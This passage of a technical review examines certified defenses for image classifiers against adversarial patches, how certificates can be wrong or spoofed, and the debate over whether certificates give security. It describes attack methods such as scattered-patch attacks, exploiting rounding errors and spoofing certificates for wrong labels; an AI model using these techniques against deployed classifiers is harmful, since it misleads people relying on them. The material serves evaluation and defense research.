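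An example shows how the rule could fail. Suppose there are 24 masks, and the network classifies the clean image correctly under all of them. The attacker adds a patch, and the six masks that hide it still give the right class. Of the other 18, one also gives the right class and 17 give the same wrong class. The right class now has seven predictions, so no class has exactly six, and the defense falls back on the majority, which is wrong by 17 to 7. The extra correct prediction could easily come from a mask that hides nearly all of the patch.

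A valid certificate would have to rule out such cases. Without that step, the 75.5% isn't an established lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the best supported figure in the table is 64.9%. An attack on CertMask that looks for this kind of split vote would be a useful test.

On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, *CertMask* lists 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser. Part of the improvement over column smoothing comes from the network, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and applied to enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

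MRCert's certified accuracy is lower because it provides an additional guarantee. The other masking defenses in the table compute certificates on clean test images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch on it. MRCert can certify some of these images too, using combinations of up to four masks. In the attack with 16×16 patches on ImageNet, it returned the right class with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the patch had fooled the base network. PatchCURE certified none of them. *MRCert* proves that such an image can't have PatchCURE's kind of certificate if its clean version had one.

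Detection defenses have higher certified accuracy but a weaker guarantee, which is only that a patch can't cause an error without also causing a warning. HiCert gives a warning if the predictions under different masks disagree, or if a mask leaves the prediction unchanged but with confidence below a threshold. It can therefore certify an image even if the network is wrong under some masks, as long as the network's confidence in those wrong answers is low. If such a mask hides the patch, the prediction either differs from the one for the full image or has low confidence, and either triggers a warning.

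A certified detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of ImageNet images against 32×32 patches, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 82.5%, but it gives false warnings on 48.6% of the clean images that its network classifies correctly. The simpler detector certifies 69.3% and gives false warnings on 16.0%. At a threshold of 0.9, HiCert certifies 82.4% and gives false warnings on 83.4%. At a threshold of 1, it would certify every image by warning about every image.

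## What an attack inside the threat set can prove

Most successful attacks hit images without a certificate, and these only lower attacked accuracy. If Patch-IFGSM changes the prediction on a certified image, the result is more serious, because three statements then contradict each other:

1. The classifier gives every image in $B(x)$ the same label as $x$. (This is the certificate.)
2. The attacked image $x'$ is in $B(x)$.
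3. The classifier gives $x'$ a different label.

At least one of the statements must be false. A single image is enough to show this, however the attacker found it. But we can't tell from the contradiction which statement is false or how many other certificates have the same fault.

A certificate guarantees that no patch in the threat set can change the predicted label, even if that label is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a cat "dog" and the program certifies the prediction. If such a patch changes the label to "cat", it refutes the certificate, but Patch-IFGSM would record no success because it counts only misclassifications. An evaluator testing certificates should count any change of label.

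Comparing totals isn't enough either. Suppose 288 of 500 images have a certificate and 330 are still classified correctly under attack. Attacked accuracy is higher than certified accuracy, as it should be, but 20 of the certified images could still be among the 170 that were misclassified. Levine and Feizi's certified lower bounds held under attack, but that doesn't show that every certificate did.

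### Locating the fault

There are five possible explanations for a broken certificate, and each has its own check.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The image isn't in $B(x)$ | Compare the two images pixel by pixel. All differences must fit in one $m \times m$ square, and all values must be valid. |
| The attacked model isn't the certified one | Run both images through the program that issued the certificate, with the same weights and settings. |
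| Rounding errors | Repeat the calculation in higher precision, in a second run and on another machine. |
| A bug in the code | Compare intermediate results with the limits that the proof sets for them. |
| A mistake in the theorem | Work through the proof with the numbers from the attacked image and find the first step that fails. |

The first two checks take little work, so it makes sense to start with them. A mismatch between models is easy to overlook. Levine and Feizi apply the threshold to logits in one place in their paper and to softmax scores in another, so two programs could both follow the paper and still count different votes.

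For column smoothing, the votes on the two images help locate a bug. The votes of the 24 bands that a 5×5 patch doesn't touch must stay the same. If one of them changes, the evaluator should compare the two inputs for that band. If the inputs differ, the program included patched pixels in a band that shouldn't contain them. If they are identical, the network's output varies between runs. If votes changed only in the eight touched bands, the program probably issued the certificate with too small a lead.

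Interval bounds allow a similar check. The evaluator runs the attacked image through the network and compares every value with the interval computed for that patch position. The first layer with a value outside its interval contains the mistake. If all values are inside their intervals, the mistake is in the final comparison or in the list of positions.

A successful attack on CertMask could point to the theorem itself, given the gap in its published proof.

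### A certifier that was wrong about most images

The clearest published case comes from a different threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel but the Euclidean length of the whole change can be at most $\varepsilon$. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several faults in a certifier that Leino and others had published. That certifier relies on a Lipschitz bound $L_k$, a limit on how fast the gap between the winning logit $z_c$ and another logit $z_k$ can change as the image changes. It issues a certificate if

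$$z_c - z_k > \varepsilon L_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq c .$$

This rule is correct as long as $L_k$ is an upper limit. Computing $L_k$ requires knowing how much each layer $M$ can stretch a vector. The program estimates this with the power method, which starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly multiplies it by $M^{T}M$, and divides the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. The program adds $10^{-9}$ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero.

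The addition is harmless unless the weights are very small. Suppose a layer has a single weight of $10^{-5}$. One step turns a vector of length 1 into one of length $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $10^{-10} + 10^{-9}$ gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and further steps shrink the vector again. In this example the program estimated the layer's stretch as $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$, below the true value of $10^{-5}$. This made $L_k$ too small, and the program issued false certificates.

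To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes essentially cancel out, so the network was as easy to attack as before, but the computed bounds became far too small. At $\varepsilon = 1.58$, the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified. Attacks then changed the prediction on 8,682 of the certified images.

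Ordinary tests might never have revealed the bug. On a network trained as Leino and others intended, the same program certified 95.76% of the test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code, and it certified 95.74%. Attacks on this network left 97.46% of predictions unchanged, more than either program certified, so the results gave no sign of a bug.

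The power method approaches the true stretch from below, so even a bug-free program can stop at a value that is too small. Fixing the rescaling would therefore not have been enough, and the replacement uses a method that approaches the true stretch from above.

A second bug concerned ties. When looking for the runner-up class, the program ignored every class whose logit equaled the winner's. If all logits were equal, it found no runner-up and issued a certificate for any $\varepsilon$. An attacker could use gradients to search for an image that makes all logits equal. A column smoothing program that left out the tie-breaking term would have a similar bug. It would certify images even when a patch could create a tie that the originally predicted class loses.

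### Certificates broken by rounding

Proofs usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every step. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They attacked a verifier meant to decide exactly whether any small change to an image alters the prediction. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they took an image on the edge of being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until the computed prediction flipped.

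They tried this on 64 images, using five ways of computing the same network on a processor or graphics card, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Each method gave between 8 and 32 successes, with the most for a fast method that has larger rounding errors.

A looser verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. The slack in its bounds acts as a buffer against rounding. Interval bounds have slack too, but slack does not guarantee correctness, because Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave false robustness results. The condition Chiang and colleagues give for a patch certificate allows a margin of exactly zero, which leaves no buffer.

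Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. They gradually changed each MNIST digit until a small network misclassified it, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust to changes of that length on the original image. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images.

Some results of this kind depend on how the evaluator measures the size of the change. For simple linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues broke up to 23.24% of certificates when they computed the length of the change with ordinary rounding. When they required an upper bound on the true length to be within the limit, the highest rate was 0.16%. Many of the other images may have been slightly outside the certified region. Patch evaluations avoid this problem because the evaluator can check exactly whether each pixel outside the square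 has its original value.

To solve the problem, Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With this method, their attack on random linear classifiers no longer succeeded. Reducing every certified limit by a small safety margin isn't enough because, as they note, it is easy to construct a classifier for which even a margin of 0.1 is too small.

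Even with careful rounding, a verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the order of additions can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their predictions accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An attacker would have to supply the network, so the risk is mainly to people who certify models from untrusted sources.

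### What rounding can do to vote counts

Column smoothing is much less exposed to rounding. The vote counts are whole numbers no larger than 32, so the computer adds them exactly. The scores behind the votes contain rounding errors, but the counting theorem holds for any network that always gives the same output for the same input, and a network with rounding errors can do that. Jia and Rinard's attack relies on a gap between the ideal network and the computed one, but the counting proof doesn't involve the ideal network.

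The guarantee can fail if the same band gets slightly different scores in different runs or on different machines. Suppose an image has 24 votes for cat and 8 for dog. Cat has the lower class number, so its lead of 16 is just enough for a certificate. In one band that the patch doesn't touch, cat's score is 0.3000001, just above the 0.3 threshold. On another machine the score is 0.2999999, so cat loses that vote. If the patch then turns eight other bands from cat to dog, dog wins by 16 to 15.

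A stricter count can prevent this. Let $\delta$ be larger than any difference between runs. The program counts a vote for the winner $c$ only if its score is at least $\theta + \delta$, and counts a vote for a rival $k$ if its score is at least $\theta - \delta$. If $n_c^-$ and $n_k^+$ are the resulting totals, the certificate requires

$$n_c^- \ge n_k^+ + 2(m+s-1) + [c>k] \quad \text{for every } k \neq c .$$

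The winner then keeps enough votes even if every borderline score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The evaluator can estimate $\delta$ by running the same images on several machines, but this doesn't prove that no larger difference will occur. Few certificates would probably be lost, because only images with both a borderline score and almost no votes to spare are affected.

### Why a failed attack doesn't confirm a certificate

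If an attack breaks none of the certificates, they may all be valid, or the attack may have missed the damaging images. In a 2023 competition for neural network verifiers, no entrant could find a counterexample to any property in one set of problems, and a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved them all. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, as *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes.

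They responded by building test cases with known answers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen images by a small margin while resisting gradient attacks elsewhere, and removed the cases that a stronger attack could solve, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports success on any of these cases must be wrong, and the tests exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a related set in which every problem has a counterexample.

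### Planting a fault in the vote count

An evaluator can also test whether Patch-IFGSM is strong enough to expose a particular bug by adding that bug on purpose. For example, a programmer might count only the bands that start inside the patch, which gives five bands instead of eight. The program would then require a lead of 10 instead of 16. Because a 2×2 patch touches exactly five bands, the program would in effect label certificates for 2×2 patches as certificates for 5×5 patches.

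About 13% of CIFAR-10 images are probably classified correctly with a lead of 10 to 15 votes. In a sample of 500, the faulty program would therefore issue about 64 unjustified certificates. Some of these images may be robust anyway, so an attack may not be able to change all 64 predictions.

The table shows how hard it is to expose different versions of the bug when the winner has the lower class number. A patch can reduce the lead by at most 16.

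| Bands counted | Lead required | Smallest reduction that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 16 | 17, which is impossible |
| 7 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

With five bands counted, the attack has to reduce the lead by at least 11, and it can't do that only by removing the true class's votes. Levine and Feizi's surrogate may therefore fail on many of these images, and a version that also raises a chosen rival's votes would be more likely to succeed.

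One broken certificate is enough to reveal the bug. If the attack has a 5% chance of success on each of the 64 images, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. At 0.5% per image, it drops to 27%. No published result shows which figure is more realistic, but the experiment is simple and requires no retraining. The evaluator changes one number in the certificate code, attacks the newly certified images and counts the successes.

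The result also helps to interpret a failed attack on the real certificates. Suppose the attack breaks a share $\pi$ of the images that the planted bug wrongly certifies. If it then breaks none of $n$ real certificates, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that a similar bug affects less than

$$\frac{3}{n\,\pi}$$

of them. With 288 certificates and $\pi = 0.2$, this limit is about 5%. If the attack never breaks a wrongly certified image, its failure on the real ones is no evidence against this kind of bug.

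A toy classifier can test the vote count more directly, because the theorem holds for any base classifier. This one votes "dog" if a band contains a white pixel and "cat" otherwise. On a black image with a white stripe seven columns wide, ten bands vote for dog and 22 for cat. The faulty program certifies the image with this lead of 12, but a correct one would not. A white 5×5 patch far from the stripe changes eight votes from cat to dog, so dog wins by 18 to 14. This exposes the bug without any search for a damaging patch.

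### Testing the attack itself

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed a general test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense. They designed it for whole-image attacks with a limit $\epsilon$ on the change. For each test image, they draw random variations well inside the limit and others exactly at the limit. They keep all layers of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. The variations at the limit are then adversarial examples by construction. If the original attack can't find any adversarial example for the modified network, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the defense works.

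An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random variations as the attack uses. If this random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy.

The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 published defenses examined. In one case, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the modified networks because the code had left a normalization step in training mode, which changed the network during the attack. When this was corrected and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time. It also reduced the defense's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

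Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, as two of the 13 cases show. In one, the attack itself was sound, but the evaluators aimed it away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because the modified networks make no mistakes on the original images. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

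Column smoothing would need its own version, since it predicts by vote instead of from a single last layer. An evaluator could choose an image with a lead of less than 16, plant one 5×5 patch at a random position, and then retrain the last layer of the band network so that this patch changes enough votes to alter the prediction, while random patches at other positions don't. Patch-IFGSM would then have to find the planted patch or another that works. This would test the search over positions and the softmax surrogate together. Trying 12,000 random patches per image would show whether the task was too easy.

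## Attacks outside the threat set

An attacked image refutes a certificate only if it belongs to the threat set $B(x)$. If the attacker uses two patches, or changes every pixel slightly, the classifier can be wrong while the certificate is still true. Such an attack can still reveal a danger that the certificate doesn't cover. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single failure can't falsify a reported accuracy under attack, because that figure already allows for failures.

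### Patches of other shapes

Many shapes with 25 pixels don't fit inside a 5×5 square. A 25-pixel diamond is seven pixels across at its widest, and a line can be 25 pixels long. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained on squares and computed new certificates for several of these shapes. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset, pixels in patch | Square | Diamond | Parallelogram | Line | Rectangle |
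|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% | – |
| MNIST, 16 | 69.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 46.7% | 55.4% |
| MNIST, 25 | 59.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 50.8% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 46.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 36.3% | 32.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3% | 30.1% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 25.1% |

The rectangle column gives the worst result over several widths and heights, some with slightly more pixels than the square.

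Each column has its own threat set and its own proofs. The 25.1% for rectangles on CIFAR-10 means that a network trained only on squares is stable enough for the program to prove some robustness to rectangles too. It doesn't mean that most square certificates also hold for rectangles. A user with only the square certificate has no guarantee against a long line.

On CIFAR-10, the losses in certified accuracy are small, at most 5.2 points for 25 pixels and 7.9 points for 16. On MNIST, certified accuracy is 27 points lower against 25-pixel lines than against squares. Chiang and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the extra pixels in some rectangles and to the small overlap between a line and a square. A 25-pixel line also spans almost the full width of a 28×28 image, so it could cut through or join strokes that no 5×5 square could reach together. But the paper reports no attack with lines,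 and the interval bounds may be looser for lines, so the networks may be less vulnerable than the drop suggests.

A proof can also cover more than the threat set it was written for. With bands four pixels wide, a column smoothing certificate for 5×5 patches holds for any change that touches at most eight bands, including changes to two separate one-pixel-wide columns anywhere in the image. An attack that fooled the classifier by changing two such columns would lie outside $B(x)$ but still refute the counting theorem.

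### Small changes to the whole image

Levine and Feizi also attacked column smoothing with small changes to every pixel. Such an attack alters all 32 bands, so a certificate would need a lead of 64 votes, but only 32 votes are cast. They wanted to check whether exposing every band at once made the classifier unusually fragile. Their attack took 50 steps of 0.5/255, so it could change a color value by at most 25/255.

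The paper shows the results only in a graph. Under this attack, column smoothing was less accurate than the undefended network, though the paper says the effect was not dramatic. Its protection against patches did not carry over to whole-image changes in this test. Part of the difference may come from column smoothing's lower clean accuracy. The true difference could also be larger than measured, because the attack on column smoothing had to rely on a surrogate's gradients.

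Certificates for whole-image changes don't cover patches either. A typical one covers any change with a Euclidean length up to 0.5. Changing a single pixel from black to white has length 1.7, so even a one-pixel patch can fall outside the guarantee.

### Patches in several pieces

PatchCleanser's proof requires one mask to hide the entire patch. The attack in *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) spreads small pieces over the image so that no single mask hides them all. The network also tends to keep predicting the wrong label when a mask hides some of them. The attacker knows the network's weights but nothing about the defense, and so has less knowledge than Chiang and colleagues assume, but more freedom over where to change pixels.

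The table shows results on ImageNet, with PatchCleanser set up for patches covering 3% of the image. The single square is the LaVAN attack. The last column is the share of attacked images that received both a wrong label and a certificate.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single square | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
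| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| DorPatch | 6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |

The first two attacks change the same number of pixels, so their results differ because of how the pixels are arranged and chosen. Scattering the pixels has less effect on its own. Under RP2, an older attack that uses several stickers, PatchCleanser kept 56.4% accuracy at the same 3% budget and certified a wrong label on 0.8% of images. When He and colleagues removed the part of their method that makes the pattern withstand masks, PatchCleanser's accuracy rose to 86.7% and it certified no wrong labels.

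The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. With 3% of the pixels changed, accuracy was 13.2%, and 40.6% of attacked images were misclassified and certified. The attack also worked on two printed photographs of street signs, with a 12% budget. On 1,000 video frames taken under different lighting, angles and distances, PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4%, compared with 100% without the attack.

The attack depends heavily on access to the network. Patterns made for one ImageNet network with a 6% budget fooled a different network only 45.3% of the time.

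PatchCleanser could use several masks at once, but the number of network runs grows quickly. With 36 mask positions, there are 630 possible pairs of masks. Certifying an image against two separate patches requires checking every combination of two such pairs, which takes about 198,000 runs. Three patches would take about 25 million. He et al. tried a version that needs less computation, applying two masks in a single round. It raised accuracy against the 3% attack only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

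Scattered changes also defeat the guarantee of column smoothing. Eight single pixels, spaced four columns apart, touch all 32 bands of a CIFAR-10 image.

A defender can certify against scattered pixels directly, but so far only against small numbers of them. Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to an attacker who may change any $k$ pixels. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the attacker can lower a first-layer output by at most the sum of the $k$ largest weights, ignoring their signs:

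$$\underline{z}_i = W_i x + b_i - \big|W_i\big|_{\text{top } k} .$$

The upper bound adds the same sum, and later layers use the ordinary interval rules. For ten pixels on CIFAR-10, this method gave 25.6% certified accuracy and 37.0% clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, which feeds the network random selections of pixels, reached 45.0% certified and 78.3% clean. Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, a third of DorPatch's smallest budget in these tests.

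### How a wrong label gets a certificate

A deployed classifier receives an image $x'$ without its true label, and someone may already have altered the image. A certificate for $x'$ guarantees that the prediction is the same throughout $B(x')$, the threat set around $x'$, whether or not that prediction is correct.

The certificate is more informative if the attacker stayed within the threat model. Suppose the attacker made $x'$ from a clean image $x$ by changing one $m \times m$ square. Changing the square back gives $x$, so $x$ belongs to $B(x')$, and the certificate guarantees that both images get the same label. The patch therefore can't have caused an error. *MRCert* uses this argument to certify images that may already contain a patch. The argument doesn't apply to DorPatch, because no single square contains all its changes.

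As long as the argument applies, a single patch can't make the defense certify a wrong label for a certified image. In He and colleagues' comparison, no single-patch attack made PatchCleanser certify a wrong label.

Under any sound certification method, an attacker who turns an image certified for one label into an image certified for another has to change pixels that no two $m \times m$ squares can cover. Suppose $x$ is certified as "stop sign", $x'$ is certified as "dog", and the two images differ only inside two such squares. Changing just one of the squares in $x$ to match $x'$ would give an image that belongs to both $B(x)$ and $B(x')$. The classifier would have to give that image both labels, which is impossible.

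### Spoofed certificates for whole-image changes

Attackers can obtain misleading certificates in the same way when the threat set limits the size of a whole-image change. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the certificate allows but hard to notice. The attack aims for a wrong label that stays the same when the image changes further.

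They tested it on randomized smoothing. Its certificates give a radius, the largest Euclidean change to the input for which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. The table gives average radii, and a larger radius means a stronger guarantee.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
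| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates for wrong labels had larger radii than the certificates for the original images. On ImageNet, the spoofed radii were only slightly larger at the lowest noise level and no larger at the other two, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe them as generally larger on average. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

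Networks trained with interval bounds were vulnerable too. For eight large CIFAR-10 networks certified against changes of up to 8/255, an average of 28.8% of clean images were right and certified. After the attack, 32.7% of images were wrong and certified. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2%. (The text of the paper gives only about 15% for the attack at 2/255, which doesn't match its own table.)

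*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) showed that much smaller changes can be enough. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only selected regions of the image. It was tested on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of defense and noise level. At a noise level of 0.25, GhostCert made a group of three smoothed networks misclassify nearly all the images, while the Shadow Attack succeeded on about 40%. When the attacker had to produce one chosen wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

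DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying, resisted attack better. GhostCert's success rate against it at the same noise level ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on how much the attacker could change the image. The Shadow Attack's rate was between 30% and 65%. The two attacks' spoofed radii against DensePure were similar, though GhostCert's were sometimes slightly smaller.

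One of Vo and colleagues' examples shows how the certificates for the original and altered images can both be true. The original has a certified radius of 0.40 and the altered image has one of 1.23. These add up to 1.63, but the images are about 4 apart, so the certified regions can't overlap. For the same photograph, the Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.28 to get a radius of 1.14.

Neither group claims to have refuted a certificate, although both titles use the word "breaking". Vo and colleagues write that GhostCert "does not invalidate the certificates produced", and Ghiasi and colleagues make the same point about their attack. Tobler and colleagues, by contrast, exposed false certificates.

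### The dispute over certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main theorem is that a certificate alone can't show whether an image has been attacked, because right and wrong predictions can both be stable. They also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". An attacker can also switch to a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover.

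The usual reply is that a guarantee applies only to its stated threat set, and that protection against some attacks is better than none. Cullen and colleagues themselves discuss a version of this reply, along with the view that researchers write for technical users who understand the limits. Levine and Feizi had already warned in 2020 that their method gives no general protection against other attacks, that a robust prediction can still be wrong, and that guarantees could make users overconfident.

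The reply is right that DorPatch and GhostCert don't lower any published certified accuracy. Those figures count only correct predictions on unattacked images and cover only the stated changes. PatchCleanser also protects well against the attacks it was designed for. It raised accuracy against the 3% single-square attack from 6.2% to 89.1%, and an attacker has to use a more elaborate pattern to avoid this protection.

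Cullen and colleagues are right about certificates on images of unknown origin. When the patch budget matched the mask size in He and colleagues' tests, attacked images received certificates about as often as clean images, and usually more often. A system that trusted every certified label would therefore have accepted many of the attacker's labels.

Cullen and colleagues also suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information users can currently act on. With PatchCleanser, a missing certificate would be a poor warning, because the defense classifies many clean images correctly without certifying them.

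Whether certificates help attackers, as Cullen and colleagues fear, depends on what the attacker already knows. A certificate rules out part of the search, which is useful to someone who can't inspect the model. An attacker with full knowledge can compute the certificate anyway, so publishing it reveals nothing new. Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates make users overconfident. They support this by argument and by comparison with privacy research, but they didn't test how people interpret certificates.

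Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a deployer can know what an attacker will do. If every attacker uses a single small patch, a certificate on the received image rules out an error caused by the patch. But the printed street signs show that an attacker in the physical world isn't limited to a single small patch.
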